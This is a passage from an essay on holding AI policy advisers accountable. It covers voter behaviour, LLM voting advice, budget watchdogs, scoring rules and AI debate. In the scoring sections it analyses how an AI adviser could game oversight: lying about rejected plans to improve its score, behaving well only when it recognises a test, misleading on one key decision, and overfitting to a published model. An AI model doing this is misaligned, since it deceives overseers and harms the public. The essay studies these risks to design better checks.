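| Same adviser, but competent governments vet it better | 75% | 72% | 51% | 47% |

In the last case, a government would have to fail five times in a row before voters' confidence fell as far as it used to after one failure. If each term produces one big result, that could take twenty years.

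It matters little that voters have trouble telling careless governments from careful ones if the three extra failures in every hundred decisions are ordinary ones, such as a tax credit that fewer people claim than expected. The country succeeds 75% of the time instead of 60%, and choosing the wrong government does little harm when governments are nearly as good as each other. But vetting might also stop a government from following the adviser into a war, and voters would struggle to identify a careless government until that happened.

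Recent theory makes the loss of selection look worse. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study politicians who are either reliably hard-working or opportunists who may shirk. They find that elections can produce good results in the long run whatever the economic conditions. But where conditions are poor for giving politicians incentives, elections never fully discipline the opportunists, and the good results come mainly from selecting hard-working politicians. A shared AI adviser could weaken both discipline and selection, since a minister's effort would affect results less and the results would reveal less about the minister.

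### Do voters punish governments for bad luck?

These models also assume that voters use the information in results sensibly. The most famous evidence against this comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people off the coast in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared his vote in the state's four beach-resort counties with his vote in the rest of the state. After allowing for his 1912 vote and for party machines in some counties, they estimated that the attacks reduced his vote in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points. If voters punish a president for shark attacks, they may also punish a finance minister when foreign demand for the country's exports falls.

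In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compared all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 with county results in every presidential election of the period. They reported that an attack lowered the vote for the president's party in that county by half a percentage point, an effect that chance could easily explain. They also ran nearly 600 placebo tests, applying the New Jersey method to states and elections with no shark attack. The estimated effect on coastal counties was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these tests and statistically significant in 27%. If the usual tests of significance were reliable, only about 5% of the placebo tests would have shown a significant effect.

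Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, reply that most shark attacks are irrelevant to their argument, because they expected an attack to affect votes only if it caused economic losses and people had someone to blame. Both conditions held in 1916, when three-quarters of shore resort rooms stood empty in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They also object to the placebo tests, because coastal and inland counties differ politically in many ways and will sometimes vote differently for reasons unrelated to sharks.

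The first reply is fair, and it makes the 97 attacks weaker evidence than they look. The second largely supports the criticism, because if votes in coastal counties often shift differently from those in inland ones for other reasons, one such shift in 1916 is poor evidence that sharks caused it. A commentary on the political science site Good Authority reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that the wider worry about voters doesn't depend on sharks. Achen and Bartels also examined droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters punished incumbents for them most of the time, a result that Fowler and Hall did not address.

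Punishing a government after a disaster isn't necessarily irrational either. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, give the example of a hurricane. The government doesn't cause the hurricane, but the damage depends on how well it maintained the flood defences. Suppose voters think the incumbent is 60% likely to be competent and a challenger 50%. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing about the incumbent and re-elect every one. With a hurricane, they see how well the government prepared and re-elect only the 60% of incumbents who turn out to be competent. A researcher would find that incumbents are re-elected less often after hurricanes, even though every voter behaved sensibly.

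Whether voters learn anything from a disaster depends on how it interacts with a government's ability. If it lowers every government's results by the same amount, sensible voters will lower their standard by that amount and the election will be unaffected. Ashworth and colleagues show that this is a special case, though earlier researchers had treated it as the normal one. In other cases, a disaster can make it easier or harder to tell good governments from bad ones.

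When governments rely on an AI adviser, a crisis could tell voters more about a government's competence than ordinary years do, though voters would have to live through the crisis first. In ordinary years, careful and careless governments following the same system might both succeed 75% of the time. In a crisis unlike anything in the system's training data, careful governments might notice that the advice no longer made sense and succeed 60% of the time, compared with 30% for careless ones. If voters had thought a government 50% likely to be careful, a failure in the crisis would lower that estimate to 36%, about the same drop as a failure would have caused before there was an adviser.

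### Relief wins votes and prevention doesn't

It is unclear what Wilson should have done about the shark attacks. Governments have more obvious choices about floods and storms, because they can pay to prevent damage or pay people who have suffered it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their data covered 3,141 US counties and left out Alaska, which does not report results by county. They compared each county with itself over time so that they would not mistake lasting differences between places, such as Florida and Ohio, for effects of spending.

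Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised a county's vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain in votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for past projects, so the next project would probably return somewhat less, but its return would have to be far lower to justify the government's priorities.

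Voters also ignored preparedness projects that started and finished within one term, so they did not seem to be ignoring preparedness just because its benefits arrive after the president has left. Of the explanations tested, the best supported was that people reward money they receive themselves. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Ashworth and colleagues also mention a different model in which even rational voters may reward relief and not prevention.

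This matters for AI advice because prevention is one of the areas where better analysis could help most. An AI adviser might calculate that rebuilding a particular flood barrier would save £2 billion. If the government rebuilds it and the flood does little damage, voters see only the bill for the barrier. A minister who wants to be re-elected could instead ask the same adviser how to distribute relief payments to win the most votes, and the advice would probably be excellent.

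### Pandering

Judging by results can also tempt politicians to do what they know is wrong. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes research by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts on pandering, which they define as choosing a policy because voters think it is best when the politician knows another would serve them better. Their example is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who opposed a plan to make the state university's teachers swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing re-election against an opponent who had made an issue of Communist influence, he proposed an oath for every state employee. His later writings show that he had expected the oath to be ineffective and contrary to the spirit of the First Amendment.

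Voters encourage pandering by asking for more proof from some politicians than from others. In a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, they re-elect a politician who does something popular unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who does something unpopular only if events prove it right. Let $q$ be the chance that the unpopular policy is the right one, and $\pi$ the chance that voters find out before the election. The chances of re-election are then

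$$\text{unpopular policy: } \pi q \qquad\quad \text{popular policy: } 1-\pi q$$

and the unpopular policy is the safer choice only if $\pi q$ is more than a half. If a finance minister is 70% sure that an unpopular tax reform is right, but voters have only a 40% chance of learning this in time, the reform gives the minister a 28% chance of re-election and dropping it gives 72%.

Even if AI analysis made the minister 95% sure of the reform, it would still offer only a 38% chance of re-election. If voters will probably not see the results before the election, even complete certainty would not make the right policy the safer choice for the minister. Superhuman advice could therefore lose much of its benefit for policies that take longer than one term to work, unless the government can persuade voters in advance. Publishing the advice might persuade them, if voters came to blame leaders more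 for rejecting a recommendation than for following it.

Incumbents who expect to lose can face the opposite temptation. They might choose a risky policy that voters dislike and that they privately think is wrong, hoping it works by luck. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this fake leadership. An AI adviser would make such gambles easier to find, since an incumbent could ask it for the policies with the widest range of possible outcomes.

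One answer is to give some decisions to people whom voters can't remove. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, compare decisions made by public vote, by elected politicians and by unelected officials, whom they call judges. Elections let the public choose and discipline officials, but they can also lead officials to pander and to neglect minorities. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, similarly argue that stronger accountability sometimes makes an official less likely to serve the public, because even rational voters may reward the wrong action when they have poor information. These arguments help justify independent courts and central banks. They are weaker support for letting an AI adviser decide, because not facing elections removes only one reason an adviser might serve the public badly.

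### Voters with AI advisers of their own

Most of these problems would be less severe if voters knew more, and AI might help them too. Hall, who helped reanalyse the shark attacks, argues this in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He compares AI with the printing press, which made information easier to get, and cites research on American newspapers. Where coverage of politicians was better, voters knew more about candidates and relied less on party labels, and legislators worked harder. Hall suggests that every citizen could have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, tracks what representatives do between elections and recommends how to vote.

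Such a delegate could make results much more informative. In the example where both kinds of government follow the same adviser, careful ones fail 25% of the time and careless ones 28%. Better vetting would have prevented the extra 3 percentage points of failures. Suppose a voter's AI could recognise all of these avoidable failures, but also wrongly called 5% of the unavoidable ones avoidable. Its report of an avoidable failure would lower the chance that the government was competent from 50% to about 23%, whereas knowing only that the policy had failed would lower it to 47%. To identify avoidable failures, the AI would need to see what the government had asked its own adviser and which warnings the government had ignored.

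Nobody seems to have tested chatbots on that task. The best recent test concerns an easier one, matching voters with parties. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. It learned where each person stood on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them, but not their age, class or usual party. They then scored both its recommendation and the person's real vote by

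$$-\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-z_i|$$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on an issue, $z_i$ the party's position according to academic experts, and $w_i$ the issue's importance to the voter. A score of zero means perfect agreement.

For just over half of the people, Gemini chose a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for. It chose a worse match for about 12%, and the same party for most of the rest. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an 11-point scale for an issue of the greatest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, which is encouraging because conventional online voting guides mostly attract people who already follow politics. But people also choose parties for reasons outside these three issues, such as competence, so the party that matches them better on the issues is not always the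 better choice.

Gemini's recommendations also favoured the far-right AfD, which it recommended to 29% of the sample. A simple formula using the same three issues and the experts' ratings chose the AfD for 19% to 20%. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may rate the parties' positions differently from the experts, but they can't tell which. If one voter in ten followed Gemini's advice, the AfD's national vote share could be about a percentage point higher than if they followed the formula.

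Hall's research found similar weaknesses. In Japan, AI models steered left-wing voters towards the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty on the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In an experiment on shareholder votes, AI reproduced professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. A political party could exploit this by testing thousands of versions of its manifesto on the most popular chatbots. Hall also found that the values AI agents expressed could drift, and that repetitive work made them more likely to voice Marxist grievances.

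Hall regards these as design problems that researchers can solve, and many probably are. For example, better access to newspapers should help with the Japanese case. Ownership is a harder problem because the companies that build the models can change an agent's behaviour at any time. Hall asks whether an agent would faithfully lodge a complaint against its own developer. He wants technical guarantees that agents follow their users' instructions, and something like the legal duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary.

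Even an AI adviser loyal to the voter would largely move the problem of checking advice from the ministry to the voter. A voter who can't check the case for eleven tax brackets also can't check a chatbot's explanation of why they failed. This is still an improvement if the voter's adviser is independent of the government's, because the government then has to satisfy a critic it did not choose.

Good but fallible criticism can also make politicians more timid. In Ashworth and Shotts's model, informed media commentary usually reduces pandering but sometimes increases it. A politician may drop a correct but unpopular policy for fear that commentators will mistakenly call it wrong. Commentators who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can make politicians more willing to pursue such policies. Millions of voters consulting the same chatbot would increase the danger, because they would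 all hear the same mistake in the week of the election.

Voters can reduce their dependence on any one system by asking several, or by asking the same question in different words. Both take little effort, and either might have revealed that Gemini was unusually favorable to the AfD. Checking whether a chatbot has been right about past governments is much harder, because a voter would need a list of its earlier judgments, recorded before anyone knew the results, and few people will keep one.

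## Could an independent body score AI advice?

Few voters will keep a record of what a chatbot predicted, but a public institution could do it for them. Many countries already have an independent scoring body, separate from the government of the day, that estimates the effects of policies or grades forecasts. Well-known examples that deal with budgets are the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB). All three make their own estimates and later publish how wrong they were. Making a useful estimate takes experts who understand a policy roughly as well as the government's advisers do, but grading an old forecast takes much less expertise, so a scoring body could still do it when the adviser is an AI system whose reasoning no economist can follow.

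### Three budget watchdogs

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the president's figures. By law, the agency estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and publishes about a thousand estimates a year, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). Its analysts also give committees confidential estimates of draft proposals, so members can change a plan before anyone else sees it. CBO makes no recommendations, because choosing a policy involves value judgments. The Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) records former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf telling British MPs that he never spoke to the president's appointees. His analysts talked to civil servants instead, which reduced the risk of political pressure.

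The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, produces the British government's official forecasts. It has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). But Parliament does not let it examine alternative policies, including the opposition's, or comment on the merits of individual measures, as Robert Chote, its first full-time chairman, explains in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024). A body with the same restriction would be poorly suited to scoring AI advice, because it could examine the policy the minister chose but not the alternatives the AI rejected.

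The CPB has more freedom. Dutch governments must use its economic forecasts, though they make their own budget forecasts. Since 1986 it has also analysed party manifestos before elections. Parties take part voluntarily, and *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (CPB, 2025) covers ten of them. It assesses the detailed measures that parties submit, which may differ from their published manifestos. The CPB found that the plans of the VVD, a centre-right party, would raise the poverty rate from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. The VVD politician Eric van der Burg accepted the finding and replied, "We are making different choices" (DutchNews, 2025). This is close to ideal accountability, because voters learned what the plan would do and a politician defended the choice.

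| | CBO | OBR | CPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 270 | About 50 | About three times as many as the OBR |
| Who leads it | A director whom the leaders of both chambers appoint for four years | Three members whom the chancellor appoints, subject to a veto by MPs | One director |
| Where it gets information | Its own analysts, who also consult civil servants | Analysts across government, with a legal right to information | Its own models, plus details from ministries and parties |
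| Opposition plans | Estimates bills from both parties | May not examine them | Analyses them if parties ask |
| Checks on its own accuracy | Every year | Every year, by law | Periodically |

### How accurate are they?

All three bodies make large forecasting errors. CBO (2026) reports that its revenue projections for the coming budget year have been wrong by an average of 6% since 1983, and its spending projections by 3%. The deficit is the difference between these two larger sums. In 2025, a 6% error in revenue would have been about $314 billion, or 18% of the deficit.

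Britain's OBR predicted in March 2024 that the government would borrow £87 billion in the following financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap mostly to higher spending, including increases that a new government announced that autumn. The OBR has to assume that the government will stick to its stated policy, however unlikely that is. Outside forecasters, who face no such rule, missed by almost as much.

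The Dutch record is similar. Verstegen (2021), in *Trefzekerheid CPB-ramingen 1991-2020*, found that the CPB's spring forecasts of the next year's economic growth were wrong by 1.4 percentage points on average. By September of the forecast year, the average error had fallen to 0.7 points. In March 2008 the CPB did not foresee the 2009 recession.

Errors of this size make it hard to judge the finance minister's AI adviser by results. The adviser promised 3% more revenue. If the ministry's ordinary revenue forecasts are as accurate as the CBO's, and their errors follow a bell curve, revenue would come in at least 3% above forecast about a third of the time even if the reform achieved nothing. A member of parliament who compares the promise with the tax office's figure will often praise or blame the adviser for the state of the economy.

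A forecast can also score well because its errors cancel out. In July 2020, the OBR published a scenario in which borrowing in 2024–25 would be £116 billion. That was only £36 billion too low, and closer than the average outside forecast, but the scenario had underestimated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion. Whoever grades an AI adviser should therefore grade the parts of a forecast as well as the total.

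Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. In January 2025, CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, but the government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariffs. By convention, CBO adjusts its projections for new laws but counts the effects of most administrative policy changes as its own errors. An AI developer with a government contract at stake would dispute such cases, so the rules should be written down before anyone knows the results.

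### Blaming the scorekeeper

Critics of the CBO cite the errors it publishes. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) takes the 6% figure from the agency's own review and argues that the CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, which makes tax cuts look less affordable than they are. An older CBO review found little consistent bias in the agency's deficit projections, which were on average 0.2% of GDP too high for the coming budget year and 0.1% too low for the sixth year. A more useful criticism, from OpenTheBooks' *Scoring the Score Keepers*, is that the agency's routine forecasts are generally reliable but its estimates for some major laws, such as the 2009 stimulus and the Inflation Reduction Act, were far off. AI systems have likewise forecast ordinary events better than the effects of policies.

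Ministers can also announce policies without an independent assessment. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts in a "mini-budget" without an OBR forecast. The pound fell, government borrowing costs jumped and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market. Within five weeks Kwarteng and the prime minister, Liz Truss, both lost their jobs. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) treats the episode as evidence of the value of independent forecasts. It also estimates from international studies that effective budget rules and an independent body to monitor them save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year in borrowing costs. This estimate is probably too high, because countries that adopt such rules may already be the ones that lenders trust.

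Investors punished Kwarteng partly because it is risky to lend to a government whose figures nobody has checked. They would have little reason to react if an education minister skipped an independent assessment of AI advice about schools. Parliament would have to impose the penalty itself, for example by refusing to vote on a major bill until the scoring body has received the forecasts.

The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders got early access to its budget report, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. In 2026, some politicians accused the OBR of dictating policy. That September, the Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected fundamental reform and warned policymakers not to blame the OBR for the hard choices that come with high debt and tight budgets. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the forecasts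 mattered so much because chancellors left themselves "razor-thin margins".

The writer Dan Davies makes a deeper objection, that rules tied to forecasts produce erratic policy. British governments have to show that they will meet their budget targets a few years ahead. Suppose a chancellor's plans meet a target with £10 billion to spare, and taxes raise £1.2 trillion. If the OBR lowers its revenue forecast by 1%, or £12 billion, the chancellor is £2 billion short and has to cut spending or raise taxes. If the OBR reverses the change six months later, the pressure disappears. Yet £12 billion is small compared with the £65 billion by which the OBR misjudged borrowing only one year ahead. Chancellors can also meet the rule on paper. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) points out that promises of future policy count towards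 the debt target even if no government ever keeps them.

Davies mainly objects to the rule, while the Treasury Committee mainly defends the forecaster, so both can be right. Elmendorf suggested to the committee that rules should allow a margin for uncertainty. That margin would be even more important with an AI adviser. If a law automatically changed tax rates whenever the adviser's forecast crossed a threshold, a small revision could be enough to change them, and anyone who could influence the forecast could influence taxes.

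Dutch parties also found a weakness in how the CPB presented its results. Laura van Geest, a former CPB director, told the same committee that the bureau once replaced some of its figures with arrows pointing up or down. Parties soon realised that an improvement of 0.1 was enough to earn an upward arrow. Seven parties declined to take part in 2023, and DutchNews' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reports the complaint that the bureau's models are "neo liberal". A scoring body can't fully escape this objection, since any model leaves some things out, but it can say which results depend on contested assumptions.

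### Grading probabilities

A body that scores AI advice would need forecasts it can grade. The finance minister's adviser predicted 3% more revenue without giving a probability. The body could require a statement such as "there is an 80% chance that revenue will rise by at least 2%". Before parliament voted, the ministry would deposit these forecasts with the body, along with its instructions to the adviser and the exact version of the system.

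The body also needs a formula that doesn't reward exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters, has this property. If the adviser believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $r$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2 = p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

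Suppose the true chance is 80%. An adviser that reports 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16, while one that reports 95% has an expected penalty of 0.1825. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 0.15 exaggeration.

Simpler formulas can reward false certainty. Suppose the body used the absolute difference between the forecast and the result. If an adviser's honest estimate was 80%, reporting it would carry an expected penalty of 0.32, while claiming certainty would carry a penalty of only 0.20. An adviser trained on those scores would learn to sound certain even when it was not.

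Even the Brier score can mislead if advisers answer different questions. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest adviser averages 0.25 on coin flips but 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance, so a company could improve its record by choosing easy questions. All advisers should therefore answer the same questions. The body should also not award a contract to the winner of a small contest, because an average forecaster may have to gamble on extreme probabilities to win.

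### How long a track record takes

An honest scoring rule is of little use without enough results. Suppose that one adviser is right 75% of the time and another 72%. The body wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one when the two are equally good. The number of independent resolved forecasts it needs from each adviser is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.72\times0.28)}{(0.75-0.72)^2}\approx 3{,}400$$

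A ministry that produced 100 such forecasts a year would need 34 years, by which time both advisers would be long obsolete.

The body needs far fewer questions if it gives both advisers the same ones. The advisers will usually be right or wrong together, and the body learns which is better only from questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the better adviser is right on 7% of questions and only the other is right on 4%, about 950 questions are enough to tell which is better. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. The body could distinguish an adviser that is right 75% of the time from one that is right half the time using about 55 forecasts from each.

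But real forecasts are rarely independent, because one recession can make hundreds of them wrong at once. If each pair of forecast errors has a correlation of 0.05, a thousand forecasts contain about as much information on an adviser's average accuracy as 20 independent ones. A scoring body should therefore spread its questions across different subjects, places and years. It could identify a terrible adviser within a year or two, but could probably never rank the best few.

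A record of hundreds of ordinary forecasts gives only limited evidence of how an AI would perform in a war or a banking crisis, but a ministry would still learn much more from it than from the developer's own account of a few successes.

### The policies nobody tries

If Parliament chooses between eleven tax brackets and five, the body can check only the forecast for the plan Parliament adopts. An adviser could therefore be completely wrong about the rejected plan without anyone finding out. It could also influence the decision by giving a deliberately false forecast for the plan it wants rejected.

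Suppose the adviser believes that plan A has a 60% chance of meeting the revenue target and plan B only 10%. The ministry always adopts the plan with the higher forecast, and the body applies the Brier score to that plan alone. If the adviser reports both forecasts honestly, the ministry adopts plan A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 5% for plan A and an honest 10% for plan B, the ministry adopts plan B. The expected penalty falls to 0.09 because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. The adviser therefore gets a better score by steering the ministry to a much worse plan, and the body can't check the false forecast for plan A because the ministry never tries that plan.

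Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder studied this problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). They showed that strict incentives for honest forecasts about every option require each option to have some chance of being chosen. The body can then divide the penalty for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If $P_i$ is the chance of choosing option $i$ and $S_i$ its Brier penalty, the expected total is

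$$\sum_i P_i\times\frac{E[S_i]}{P_i}=\sum_i E[S_i]$$

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by steering the ministry towards a predictable failure. For example, if the ministry adopted the favoured plan with a probability of 95% and the other with 5%, the penalty for the less likely plan would be multiplied by 20. An honest adviser would now expect a total penalty of 0.33, while one that lied about plan A would expect 0.63.

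This would be very hard to defend in parliament. One time in 20, a lottery would make the government adopt a tax plan it thought was worse. Reducing the chance to 1% would help, but the penalty would then be multiplied by 100, so a single unlucky result could dominate an adviser's record. Lotteries are more acceptable when two plans look almost equally good or when little depends on the choice. But an adviser that knew which decisions involved a lottery could be dishonest only in the others.

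Chen and colleagues also offer a way to avoid lotteries. The ministry can ask one adviser for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each plan, and reward it according to how well the chosen plan works. The adviser in the example would then do best by recommending plan A. But parliament would not get the reliable figures for plan B that it needs to debate the choice. The reward would also encourage the adviser to hit the target by any available means, such as collecting next year's taxes early.

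All of this assumes that the AI system will try to score well. Scores affect its behaviour only if the developer trains it on them or modifies the system to keep a contract.

### What trials can add

Seeing what happens after a policy is adopted doesn't show what the policy caused. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a US think tank, compares White House economic projections with actual results. The president's economic advisers projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, but growth was around 2.5% in the 2025 fiscal year and 2.2% in 2026. CRFB cautions that the gap doesn't necessarily show that the advisers misjudged the effects of particular laws, because many other things changed too.

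Randomised trials solve much of this problem. The government could, for example, introduce the new tax credits in districts chosen by lottery. A scoring body could collect AI forecasts before every government trial and compare them with the measured effects. This would extend Vivalt's tests of language models to the government's own programmes and produce evidence about policies that parliament eventually rejects.

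The trials have to be large enough to detect small effects. Suppose employment growth normally varies between districts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A trial in 20 of 200 districts would have an 80% chance of detecting a job loss of 1.3 points, but would miss a loss of half a point about four times in five. A trial in 100 districts would have the same chance of detecting a loss of about 0.8 points. The finance minister's adviser promised no job losses, and a small trial that found none would be weak evidence that the adviser was right.

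Governments can't test every policy in a randomised trial. A country has only one central bank interest rate, and it can't run a trial of going to war. A scoring body could publish a separate grade for advice that trials have tested, so that a good record on tax credits didn't make advice about a war seem more reliable than it was.

### Tests an adviser can remember or recognise

The quickest way to build a track record would be to ask an AI system about old decisions whose results are already known, but its training data may include those results. In March 2008, the CPB failed to forecast the 2009 recession. Any current model asked to repeat that forecast has probably been trained on thousands of articles about the financial crisis. If a model has memorized the answers to 40% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it will score 76%. It would look better than a system that had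 memorized none of the answers and got 72% right, although it would be much worse at advising on anything new.

Removing names and dates from old cases helps only a little, because a model can often recognise a crisis from its details. Unpublished government data works better. A ministry could test advisers on small programmes whose results exist only in its files, then switch to new programmes once those results become public. Questions about the future are still the most reliable, though their answers take longer to arrive.

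An adviser might also behave well only when it recognises a test. The body could reduce this risk by grading the forecasts that ministries actually use, so that there is no separate test to recognise. But an adviser could still be honest about hundreds of minor decisions and mislead the ministry about an important one. If one recommendation out of 500 were misleading, a random sample of 100 would have a 20% chance of including it. The body should therefore examine every recommendation that would cost more than a set amount and sample the rest.

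Publishing a model, as the CBO often does, creates another difficulty, because a capable adviser can test many plans on it and submit the one that scores best. Suppose the model misjudges each tax plan by a random amount with a standard deviation of £2 billion. If the adviser tests ten equally good plans, the one with the best score will look about £3 billion better than it is, on average. With 1,000 plans, the exaggeration grows to about £6.5 billion. This can happen even if the adviser doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Dutch parties did something similar with the arrows, but an AI system could do it far more thoroughly. The body could evaluate the submitted plan again with a model that the adviser hasn't seen, and publish that model after the vote.

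### Evaluators inside AI companies

An independent body needs little help from an AI company to compare an adviser's forecasts with results, but it needs access to the system to find out whether the adviser can tell when it is being tested, or whether an update has changed its behaviour. AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

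These arrangements improve on investigations in which outsiders could not query the model. But they concern the safety of AI systems, and nobody has yet used them to grade policy advice. They also depend on the companies' consent. An act of Parliament lets the OBR demand information from a reluctant ministry. A body for AI advice would need a similar legal right to test the system a ministry uses, including versions the company has since replaced. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a draft US bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

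The body would need enough money to use its legal rights. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that underfunding is a bigger danger to such an institution than the dismissal of its head, because a dismissal is very visible. Curtice and colleagues point out that the OBR has to negotiate its budget from within the Treasury's allocation, and they recommend that Parliament set it instead. A body that graded AI advice would face the same conflict of interest if it were funded by the ministries that used the advice, and a worse one if it were funded by AI companies.

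The body would also have to pay for its own AI. People can grade old forecasts with a spreadsheet, but the body's economists will have as much trouble with the 400-page explanation as the ministry's did. They would need a system trained differently from the ministry's, to avoid repeating its mistakes. Suppose the body's system predicts that the reform will reduce revenue by 1%, while the ministry's adviser still predicts a 3% increase. At least one must be badly wrong, but the economists may not be able to tell which before parliament votes.

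## Could rival AI advisers debate before legislators?

When two AI systems disagree about a tax reform and no economist can follow either analysis, parliament could have them debate before a judge less capable than either system, such as a member of a parliamentary committee. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It rests on their claim that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

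### How a weak judge could catch a liar

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose one system says there are 26. It then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If its two counts add up to 26, at least one must be wrong, because the true counts are 15 and 10. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the first system divides that half again, and so on. After at most seven divisions, only one number is left. It might be 51, which the judge can see is not prime because it equals 3 × 17. Twenty divisions are enough for the numbers up to a million.

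The judge never has to count the primes. If the total is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts that make it up must also be wrong, and the opponent has a reason to find it. In the same way, halving the AI adviser's 400-page explanation nine times would narrow the dispute to a single page.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes into which computer scientists sort problems. A computer can solve problems in the class P reasonably quickly. For problems in the larger class NP, it can quickly check a solution that somebody else supplies, so one adviser can help a weak judge with these. Adding an opponent extends the judge's reach to questions of the form

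$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that for the question $q$ there is a claim $x$ that the judge $H$ will accept whatever objection $y$ the opponent raises. Each extra round adds another claim or objection. With enough rounds, the judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

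This proof assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, that the judge evaluates the last step correctly, and that the question has an exact answer. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), later theoretical work has produced provably correct rules of debate for some limited classes of problems, but it remains unclear whether debate can break down highly complex ones.

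### A committee hearing on the tax reform

Suppose income tax brings in £300 billion a year. The ministry's AI adviser forecasts that the reform will add £9 billion, or 3%, while the opposition's adviser forecasts £7 billion. The committee's chair asks the ministry's adviser to break down its forecast by taxpayers' income. It attributes £5 billion of the increase to people earning less than £150,000 and £4 billion to people earning more. The opposition's adviser accepts the first figure but disputes the second.

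The chair then asks how much more the second group would pay if nobody changed their behaviour. The advisers agree that increasing the top rate from 45% to 48% on £200 billion of income would bring in £6 billion. They disagree only about how much of this the government would lose as people worked less or found ways to avoid the tax.

The people affected earn £300 billion in total, and would keep 52p of each extra pound instead of 55p. If $e$ is how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates, the loss is roughly

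$$0.48\times e\times\frac{3}{55}\times £300\text{ billion}\;\approx\; £7.9\text{ billion}\times e$$

The ministry's adviser assumed that $e$ was 0.25, which gives a loss of £2 billion. The rival uses 0.5, which gives a loss of £4 billion, and this difference in $e$ explains the whole disagreement. The rival adds that the ministry's adviser took 0.25 from a study of employees, although many of the people affected own businesses and can choose when to pay themselves.

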